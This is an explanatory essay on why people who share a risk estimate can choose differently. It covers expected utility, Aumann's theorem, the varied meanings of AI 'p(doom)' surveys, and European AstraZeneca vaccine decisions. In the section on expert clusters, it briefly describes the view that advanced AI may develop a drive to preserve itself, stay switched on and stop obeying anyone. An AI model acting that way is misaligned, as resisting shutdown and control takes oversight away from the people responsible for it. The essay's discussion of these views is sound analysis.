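# When researchers agree on a risk estimate but disagree about what to do

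## How can two people agree on a risk and still disagree about what to do?

People who agree that something is dangerous can still make opposite choices, as two researchers at the AI company Anthropic did in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, stayed, although he wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

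Decision theory is the branch of philosophy and economics that studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard version separates a person's beliefs from their wants. Probabilities express the beliefs, and numbers called utilities express how good or bad each outcome would be. A risk estimate like 10% expresses only a belief, so deciding what to do also requires utilities and further beliefs about what the available actions would change.

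### What a probability of 10% is

A figure like Hubinger's cannot be a frequency, because nobody can count how many civilisations have built advanced AI and survived. The Next Web stressed that it was a personal estimate, and that such numbers about unprecedented events are not measurements. They fit what philosophers call the subjective interpretation of probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is that something will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this interpretation back through the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan.

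The classic way to measure how strongly a person believes an event will happen is to ask what price they would put on a bet. If a bet pays one dollar when the event happens and nothing otherwise, someone who would buy or sell it at ten cents has a 10% degree of belief in the event. Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that the world will end, so philosophers ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

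Some people have no single fair price for the bet. They might buy it only at three cents or less and sell it only at thirty or more. If a journalist presses them for one number, they may still answer 10%. That answer is a point estimate, a single probability given without the range behind it, so readers can't tell it from the 10% of someone who would gladly buy or sell at ten cents.

Ten per cent is also a fairly ordinary figure to work with. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

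### The arithmetic of a precaution

A precaution is a step that lowers a risk before harm is certain but requires giving something up. The usual way to judge one is by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products for each option, and picking the option with the highest total.

Call the risk of disaster without the precaution p and the risk with it q. The disaster would be a loss of L, and the precaution costs C, which includes everything given up by taking it, such as delayed benefits. Set the value of carrying on safely, with no precaution and no disaster, at zero. The two options then come to:

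- without the precaution: −p × L
- with the precaution: −q × L − C

The precaution is the better choice when the second total is higher, which rearranges to

(p − q) × L > C.

In words, take the precaution when the drop in risk, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost. (This charges the cost in full even if the disaster comes anyway. If everyone dies, nobody is left to miss the delayed benefits, so strictly the cost should shrink a little. At the probabilities used here the correction is tiny.)

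Suppose Mira and Jonas both put the risk at 10% and the loss at 100. Mira thinks a precaution would cut the risk to 4% at a cost of 2. Jonas agrees about the cost but thinks the risk would fall only to 9%. Later he comes to agree with Mira that the risk would fall to 4%, but by then he has noticed that the precaution costs much more than she supposed.

| | Risk without | Risk with | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Take it? |
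|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 10% | 4% | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Jonas, at first | 10% | 9% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Jonas, later | 10% | 4% | 6 | 8 | No |

The first column is the same in every row because everyone agrees on p. People who agree on p can still disagree about q, L and C, and a large enough difference in any of them can reverse the decision.

Only the ratio of C to L matters, since the condition is equivalent to p − q > C/L. Mira and Jonas each chose to rate the disaster 100, but this shows less agreement than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that utility scales have no common zero or unit, so one person's 100 cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions. If Jonas thinks the disaster is half as bad as Mira does, compared with everything else they care about, the difference will appear in the number Jonas assigns to the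 cost.

Some precautions reduce the severity of a loss without changing its probability. Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, use the economists' term self-insurance for these measures, and self-protection for those that lower the probability. A rule against candles is self-protection against fire, and a sprinkler is self-insurance. At a risk of 10%, cutting the damage from 100 to 40 lowers the expected loss by 6, as does cutting the risk to 4% while the damage stays at 100. There is little room for self-insurance against extinction, which is one reason arguments about it concentrate on probability.

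Weather forecasters have used a simple version of this inequality since the early twentieth century. In their cost-loss model, which Richardson sets out in *Predictability and economic value*, protection removes the whole loss, so q is zero and the rule is to act when the probability exceeds C/L. This ratio is the break-even probability, at which acting and not acting are equally good. Richardson collects ratios from earlier studies of real users, including 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If an orchardist and a road authority each face a 10% chance of the weather they fear, the orchardist should protect the crop and the road authority should not grit the roads. Neither has misread the forecast, and a better forecaster could not make them agree. Richardson concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold for a user without knowing that user's ratio.

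People who agree on a risk can also disagree about which decision rule to use. Expected utility averages over outcomes, but some people care more about the worst ones. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) gives the example of a month in which each day has a one in thirty chance of a damaging freeze and protection costs a tenth of the damage. Someone who wants the lowest average loss should set the warning system to give false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, while someone who wants to keep the total for a really bad month as low as possible should accept false alarms on 23% of them. By Stephenson's formulas, the first person would get about three warnings a month and the second about seven, although the probabilities, costs and losses are the same for both.

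Other people depart from the averaging rule because they value certainty. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known demonstration in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many also prefer a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when the remaining tickets pay nothing. Either preference is consistent with the rule by itself, but the two together break it. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no way of valuing the prizes yields both. Whether such people are irrational has long been disputed, but they know every probability involved, so they disagree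 with an expected-utility maximiser about how to use the numbers.

### What full agreement would take

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard answer to how much Mira and Jonas would have to share before they had to make the same choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, states are the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control, outcomes are the good or bad things that can result, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, those preferences can be represented by a single probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes, and the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

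Two people who both maximise expected utility and share all the same probabilities and utilities must rank every act in the same order, because they are doing the same calculation. So if two expected-utility maximisers disagree about what to do, they disagree about some probability or utility, even if they have not found it yet. The economist Philippe Mongin writes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) that these are the only two considerations that can justify or dispute a ranking of acts within the theory.

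Agreement about a single event falls a long way short of this. In Savage's framework "disaster happens" is not even a proper state if the precaution affects whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with a smoker who is wondering whether to quit. It would be natural to list the states by how long the smoker lives, but smoking changes that. Savage's theory needs states that the choice leaves alone, such as how this smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco. The same repair, applied to Mira and Jonas at the start of their argument, brings their disagreement into the open:

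| State of the world | Mira | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster comes with or without the precaution | 4% | 9% |
| Disaster comes only without the precaution | 6% | 1% |
| No disaster either way | 90% | 90% |

The top two rows add up to 10% for both people. Only the middle row matters for deciding whether to act, and their figures for it differ by a factor of six. Someone who feared that the precaution could backfire would need to add a row for a disaster that happens only if the precaution is taken, and subtract that figure from the middle one.

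A theorem gives some support to the hope that honest conversation would close such gaps. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. Each then learns something different and arrives at a new probability, a posterior, for some event. Aumann proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each person must know the other's number, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their numbers and trust each other meet this condition.

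The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Mira and Jonas commonly know to contain the truth. Mira's posterior is the same whatever she has learned within that set, so it must equal the probability of the event given the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Jonas's posterior, and because they share a prior, the two posteriors must be equal.

Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias, where both people start by thinking every bias equally likely. One sees a toss land heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, while the other sees another toss land tails and puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other saw a single toss, they can work out what the other saw by exchanging these numbers, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but the theorem implies that they will reach the same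 number if they keep exchanging revised ones.

Experts often fail to agree on probabilities. Aumann conceded that even people who respect each other's opinions "disagree heartily" about them. This might count against the assumption that they share a prior, or it might mean that they suspect each other of systematic bias.

Even where Aumann's theorem applies, it covers only beliefs, not utilities or choices. Whether the precaution works is a question of fact, so under the theorem's conditions Mira and Jonas should converge on q as well as p, which would end their first disagreement. Their later disagreement might remain. If Jonas puts the cost at 8 because he has wrongly forecast the precaution's effects, talking may correct that. But if the 8 reflects how much he cares about what the precaution gives up, there is no hidden evidence to exchange, and the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement.

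### Agreeing on the act for incompatible reasons

People can also disagree about a risk and agree about what to do. In a paper written in 1997 and published much later, Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people want the same act for contradictory reasons. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poorer country's citizens want the old way of life to end, and they expect the bridge to end it by bringing in many foreign goods and people. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience, so both groups vote for it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident.

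The mathematics takes one line. Suppose that act *a* yields outcome *c* if event E occurs and outcome *d* if it does not, while act *b* yields them the other way round. The expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* is

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (u(*c*) − u(*d*)).

Both brackets are positive for someone who thinks E likely and prefers *c*, and both are negative for someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers *d*. The product is positive in each case, so both people choose *a* despite their opposite beliefs and values.

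Mongin challenged the Pareto principle, the rule in economics that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He argued that a unanimous vote for the bridge gives an outside funder no good reason to build it, because the citizens' reasons cancel out.

Agreement on a policy can also be fragile. Suppose Mira expects a precaution to cut the risk from 10% to 4%, Jonas expects it to cut the risk from 10% to 9%, and it costs only 0.5. Both support it, because Mira expects it to reduce the expected loss by 6 and Jonas expects a reduction of 1. If the cost rises to 1.5, Jonas no longer supports it. Their support for the same policy is therefore weak evidence that they have the same reasons, much as their agreement on the 10% risk is weak evidence that they will support the same policy.

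Two people who both answer 10% may part ways because:

- they have different events, dates or conditions in mind;
- caution costs one of them more than the other;
- they value the possible gains and losses differently;
- they disagree about whether the precaution, such as slowing AI down, would lower the risk;
- they disagree about what one person's decision to take or leave a job would change;
- one of them expects to learn something useful by waiting;
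- one of them avoids options whose probabilities are poorly known, an attitude called ambiguity aversion;
- one of them suspects that the calculation is wrong or leaves a danger out;
- they hold different principles about when a threat of serious harm calls for action.

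## Do people who give the same number mean the same thing?

Mira and Jonas agreed on 10% because both were answering the same question, but people who argue about AI are often answering different ones. They tend to ask each other for a "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the exact event varies with the speaker. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of its meanings: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds a superintelligent system. Someone can think the first very unlikely and the last nearly certain.

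People who give different numbers can also agree. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) collects the estimates of three researchers who backed Coxon's warning in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Hubinger's was above 10% within a decade. Irving's was about 50%, with no date. Williams gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. If all three mean the same disaster, one person could hold all three views. Suppose they see a 60% chance that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, a 70% chance of disaster within three years in that case, and a 20% chance of disaster at some point otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, and the risk within a decade is at least 42%, which is above Hubinger's 10%.

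### Which disaster, and by when?

Suppose Mira's 10% is for human extinction alone, while Jonas's 10% also covers disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. If Jonas thinks extinction accounts for only a fifth of his 10%, he gives it a probability of 2%.

The collapse of civilisation is also a different event from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and that some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. It is unclear which of these events many well-known estimates cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that "something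 goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of things turning out "catastrophic" at 20%. Both estimates could include extinction, but they aren't estimates of extinction specifically.

"Catastrophe" can cover much smaller events than these. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds in late 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating the severity only of those they knew about. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average probability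 of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual.

Readers could easily mistake that for a 10% chance of the end of the world. Saeri and colleagues compare it with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. The forecasters were different people, so the difference in definition must explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, until pilot testing showed that some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

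Dates can matter just as much. A person who says 10% without a date could mean 10% per decade or 10% by 2100. If the danger were the same in every decade, a 10% risk per decade would grow to about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54, with 7.4 decades left), while a 10% risk by 2100 would be about 1.4% per decade. The danger from a new technology probably won't be that even.

In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, varied both the event and the date it asked about. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and asked them to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The concerned group were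 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year. They also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. This set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The median answers were:

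| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's figure is more than 160 times the sceptics' in the first row and less than five times theirs in the second. But the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to about 27. The groups are close on both measures only over the longer period.

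The two groups still disagree a great deal about timing. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12% to the following century and 20% to the eight centuries after that. When the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If someone had asked only about the next thousand years, the groups would have seemed to agree fairly well, even though the concerned group expected the trouble within a lifetime and the sceptics mostly expected it to fall on distant descendants. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the figures can't show how common either view is.

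### What does the number assume?

Some estimates assume that somebody builds the technology. Mira might think there is a 40% chance that someone will build AI this century that outperforms people at every task, and a 10% chance of disaster if someone does. Mira's overall estimate of the risk from such AI this century is then only 4%.

Other estimates assume that nobody does anything about the danger, and this matters for the arithmetic of a precaution. That calculation needs the risk without the precaution, p, and the risk with it, q. A forecast of what will actually happen is neither. It is an average of the two, weighted by the probability s that the world takes the precaution:

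forecast = s × q + (1 − s) × p.

Suppose Mira and Jonas both put the risk at 10%, and both think the precaution would cut it to 4%. Mira's 10% is p, the risk without the precaution. Jonas's 10% is a forecast that includes a 50% chance that the world will take the precaution. His p must then be 16%, because the average of 4% and 16% is 10%. If the disaster would be a loss of 100, the precaution avoids an expected loss of 6 by Mira's figures and 12 by Jonas's. If the precaution costs 8, Jonas should favour it and Mira should oppose it.

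Forecasters sometimes lower their estimates because they expect more caution. Six of the concerned participants in the 2023 project lowered theirs over the eight weeks, and three of the six cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. It would make little sense to cite that lower figure as a reason for less caution, since it partly depends on the caution the participant expected.

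Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates under two scenarios, business as usual and one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5% under business as usual and about 12% with those efforts. The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

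### Limits and averages

Hubinger's "above 10%" is a lower limit, so it is consistent with a belief of either 11% or 90%. People who repeat it as "10%" report an estimate that Hubinger did not give.

Estimates can vary even more among people who share only an upper limit. The organisers of the 2023 project picked their sceptics from people who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The sceptics' first estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe ranged from one in a billion to 3%. The organisers expected everyone in the concerned group to be above 10%, but that group's first estimates ranged from 4% to 65%.

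People can sometimes decide using only a limit on the probability. If a precaution would remove the whole risk and the break-even probability is 5%, anyone who puts the risk above 10% should take it, however far above. But "above 10%" isn't enough to decide if the break-even probability is 30%.

Averages raise a different problem, because very different sets of answers can produce the same one. The experts in the Delphi study did not give a single severity score for each risk. They divided 100 points among five levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was. Here are two made-up answers:

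| Level of harm | Mira | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 1 | 30 |
| 2. Minor | 14 | 10 |
| 3. Substantial | 70 | 20 |
| 4. Severe | 14 | 10 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 1 | 30 |
| Average level | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Jonas and Mira both expect "substantial" harm on average, but Jonas thinks a catastrophe is thirty times as likely as Mira does. Saeri and colleagues report a similar disagreement in the real panel. The median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. Reporting only the median scores would have made the panel look much more united than it was.

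The type of average matters too. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, so at least half said 5% or less. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Both averages correctly summarize the same answers, so a speaker can pick whichever suits the argument.

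One person's 10% may also be an average of different estimates. Mira might be confident that the risk is about 10%, while Jonas thinks it is either 1% or 19%, depending on which of two equally likely theories is right. If they must choose now and can't revise the choice, this difference doesn't affect the expected utility of their options. It matters if they can find out more before choosing.

### How much the wording changes the answer

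*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes three versions of the extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Each participant who got the question saw only one version. One was about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another was about the same outcome within the next 100 years. The third was about it happening because humans were unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

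The second and third versions each describe a narrower event than the first, so neither can be more probable. But in the 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical answer was twice as high for loss of control as for AI advances in general, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. So a person who answered 5% to the general question and a person who answered 10% to the narrower one may disagree less than it seems, or not at all.

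Some researchers object to asking the question at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already believe in the danger. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published averages overstate how much risk researchers in the field see. It is not known how many did.

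A more recent survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), gave much higher figures. The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the general question, adding that AI development would be "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The added word may have raised the figure, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the surveys. The audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a lot in the two years or more between the surveys.

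Questions without numbers are even vaguer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a 2% risk deserves serious work and that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

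### The same number for different reasons

Field found that the experts' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool that won't have its own goals and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, AI is more like an uncontrollable agent, and a sufficiently advanced system will develop a drive to preserve itself. On average, the first group wanted advanced AI sooner and worried about it less. But the clusters are only tendencies, and a person from each could put the risk at 10%. The first might fear that terrorists will use an obedient AI to make a weapon, and so want strict checks on who uses the systems. The second might fear that AI will stop obeying anyone, and expect such checks to do little about that.

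The least worried experts in the survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and staying switched on. The 2023 project is evidence that reading more about these ideas would not make sceptics worry. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on reading, discussion and forecasting, and could summarise the other side's arguments well by the end, but their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

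Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points where such arguments diverge. They took transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many guests from AI, and used language models to break down what each guest said about the risks into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

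The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. The models searched each of these contradictory pairs for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares each kind's share of root disagreements with the share expected if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every premise. Disputes about definitions make up the small remainder.

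| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The optimists and pessimists mostly accepted the same facts about today's AI but disagreed about how it would develop and whether people could recover from its failures.

People often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could miss them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models also inferred unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises identified. They add that the 2023 project also pointed to causes and forecasts, even though participants had two months to bring up moral differences.

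But the low share for values may reflect the topic, since whether AI will destroy humanity is a question of belief. Values matter more when people decide what to do, as one of the paper's examples suggests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that AI will eliminate jobs. Altman was not worried about the transition, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. The models traced their difference to four root disagreements. Two were about causes, namely whether the gains would spread widely and whether displaced workers would find new jobs without help from policy. The other two were about values, namely whether the transition was desirable on balance and whether it called for urgent action even if it benefited people on average.

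### What to settle before the agreement counts

Before Mira and Jonas conclude that they agree on 10%, they need a question that specifies the event, the date and the condition precisely enough that a stranger could later tell whether the event had happened. They might ask for the probability that AI causes the human population to fall below one million before 2100, if no government restricts the development of more capable systems. Each should then give a best estimate, not an upper or lower bound, and the range of figures they would consider reasonable. They should also estimate the probability of lesser disasters, since a precaution may prevent those too.

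Next they should answer the same question assuming that governments do impose the restriction they are arguing about, which gives them q as well as p.

It would also help to ask Mira and Jonas what news would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said the risk of an existential catastrophe would be higher, eight said lower, and four said it would make no difference. The sceptics and the concerned group were each split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show how dangerous AI had become. If Mira would raise the 10% estimate on that news and Jonas would lower it, they would no longer agree once the news arrived.

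## What if caution costs one side more than the other?

Two people who agree on the event, the date and the probability can still disagree about what to do because caution is a greater burden for one of them. European health authorities were in roughly this position in spring 2021, when a few people developed rare blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The authorities read much the same reports, but some kept using the vaccine while others restricted it or stopped using it.

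Stopping the vaccine was a precaution against clots, but some people would catch COVID-19 without it. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, precautions often create risks of their own. In the precaution inequality, the harm from those risks belongs in C, the cost. Here C depended on how widespread COVID-19 was, who was still waiting for a vaccine, and how soon they could get a different one.

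### What the authorities decided

On 11 March Denmark suspended the vaccine for two weeks. It was too early to tell whether the vaccine had caused the clots, but Denmark acted on "a precautionary principle", according to the Danish Health Authority's *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021). By 15 March, 18 countries had suspended it, according to Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden's *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (2022). Three days later the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, announced that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 15 governments brought the vaccine back within hours.

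On 7 April the EMA concluded that the vaccine probably caused the clots. It still held that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults of all ages, and repeated this later that month in *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*.

The United Kingdom's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also confirmed on 7 April that it was not recommending any age limit. But the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI, 2021), which advises on who should get which vaccine, recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine if one was available. A month later, JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) extended the advice to healthy adults under 40.

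Denmark went furthest. On 14 April it became the first EU country to drop the vaccine from its programme, as Buttler and Wienberg (2021) reported in *Denmark has dropped AstraZeneca from its vaccine rollout*.

The EMA judges whether a vaccine does more good than harm for someone who might be exposed to the virus, and national authorities decide how to use it. Tanja Erichsen of the Danish Medicines Agency said that Denmark's decision did not mean her agency disagreed with the EMA, according to DKNyt's *AstraZeneca trækkes ud af dansk vaccineprogram*.

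### How far the risk figures agreed

The published estimates of the clot risk were less alike than this suggests:

| Source of the estimate | What it counted | Cases per million people |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA, 7 April | Clots with low platelets, UK | 4 |
| EMA, 7 April | Clots with low platelets | 10 |
| Danish Health Authority, 13 April | Clots in the brain's large veins, under-65s in Denmark and Norway | 25 |
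| JCVI's deputy chair, 7 May | Clots with low platelets, UK | 10–20 |

In April the Danish figure was six times the British one. Differences in method explain some of the gap. The MHRA divided the 79 cases reported to it by 20.2 million doses. Danish and Norwegian researchers searched health registers, which can reveal cases that nobody reports, and they studied a younger group, mostly health workers.

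The Danish figure also rested on very few cases. The Danish Health Authority's memo on the decision, *Vedr. fortsat udrulning af COVID-19 vaccine i Danmark uden Vaxzevria* (2021), lists only two Danish reports of the full syndrome (clots with low platelets) among 149,885 vaccinated people. That is 13 per million, and one more case would have made it 20.

Meanwhile the British estimate rose from below 1 per million in mid-March to 10–20 per million by May. The biostatistician Sheila Bird, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to JCVI advice*, thought the April alert had prompted people to report older cases.

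The authorities also interpreted the evidence on age differently. British data suggested that younger adults had a higher risk of clots, while the Danish authority thought the data were too limited to distinguish between age groups.

So the authorities agreed that the danger was real, rare and often fatal, but they did not agree on a numerical estimate of the risk. We can test whether the estimate influenced their decisions by holding it fixed and changing everything else.

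### One clot risk, opposite verdicts

The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to explain risks to the public, did this in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). It compared the clots with admissions to intensive care, which it considered about as serious. Its figures, below, are per 100,000 vaccinated people. The last three columns show how many intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks at three levels of infection.

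| Age | Clots | 2 infections per 10,000 a day (UK in March) | 6 per 10,000 (UK in February) | 20 per 10,000 (peak of the second wave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

At March's infection level, the vaccine would cause more clots among people in their twenties than the number of admissions it would prevent. At February's level it would prevent two admissions for every clot it caused, and at the winter peak it would prevent six. The clot risk is 1.1 at all three levels. The break-even point is about three infections per 10,000 people a day, so two countries with infection rates on either side of it could give a 25-year-old opposite advice without disagreeing about the vaccine.

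For people in their sixties, the vaccine's benefits far outweigh its risks at every level. The table also understates the benefits because it leaves out milder hospital cases, long COVID, infections passed on to others, and any protection after 16 weeks.

The same method helps explain the committee's move from 30 to 40. By the end of April, infections in the UK had fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). If the table's figures shrink in proportion, the vaccine would then prevent about 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, against a new estimate of 1.5 clots. For people in their forties, it would prevent about 1.6, against 1.2 clots. On these figures, the admissions prevented begin to outnumber the clots at about 40, where the committee set its new limit.

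For people in their thirties, the vaccine's risk clearly exceeded its benefit only after both the infection rate and the clot estimate had changed. With March's infection rate and the new clot estimate, the benefit would still have been larger, by 2.7 to 1.5. With April's infection rate and the old clot estimate, the two would have been roughly equal.

All these comparisons are between the AstraZeneca vaccine and no vaccine. Adam Finn, a professor of paediatrics quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that someone in their thirties was clearly better off with it than without, given the wave of infections expected later in the year. But the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had shown no sign of causing the clots and were an even better choice. Britain expected to have enough Pfizer doses to avoid slowing its vaccination programme.

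The Winton Centre points out that a person who would have to wait for the other vaccine has to weigh the clot risk against the risk of catching COVID-19 in the meantime. Its table can be used to estimate roughly how long a wait is worthwhile. At March's infection level, and assuming that both vaccines protect equally well and at once, it was worth waiting up to about 22 weeks to avoid the clot risk for someone in their twenties, five weeks for someone in their thirties and four days for someone in their fifties. At the winter peak, the wait would shrink to two and a half weeks for someone in their twenties and less than four days for someone in their thirties.

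The JCVI recommended a different vaccine for people in their thirties only while infections stayed low, alternatives were available and the programme did not slow down. If one of these conditions worsened, any authorised vaccine would be better for this age group than none.

### Why Denmark stopped

Without the AstraZeneca vaccine, Denmark's programme would run about two weeks late. The Danish Health Authority estimated how that delay would affect 200,000 people, the number it could fully vaccinate with the doses in question. It expected about one extra admission to intensive care among people aged 65 to 69 and fewer than one among those aged 50 to 54. Giving all 200,000 the vaccine would cause about five clots in the brain.

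With the EMA's clot figure instead of Denmark's, the expected number of clots falls from five to two, which is still more than the vaccine would prevent in either group. With the MHRA's April figure, it falls to 0.8 and the choice is close. So the higher risk estimate made Denmark's case look stronger, but only the lowest estimate would have put that case in doubt.

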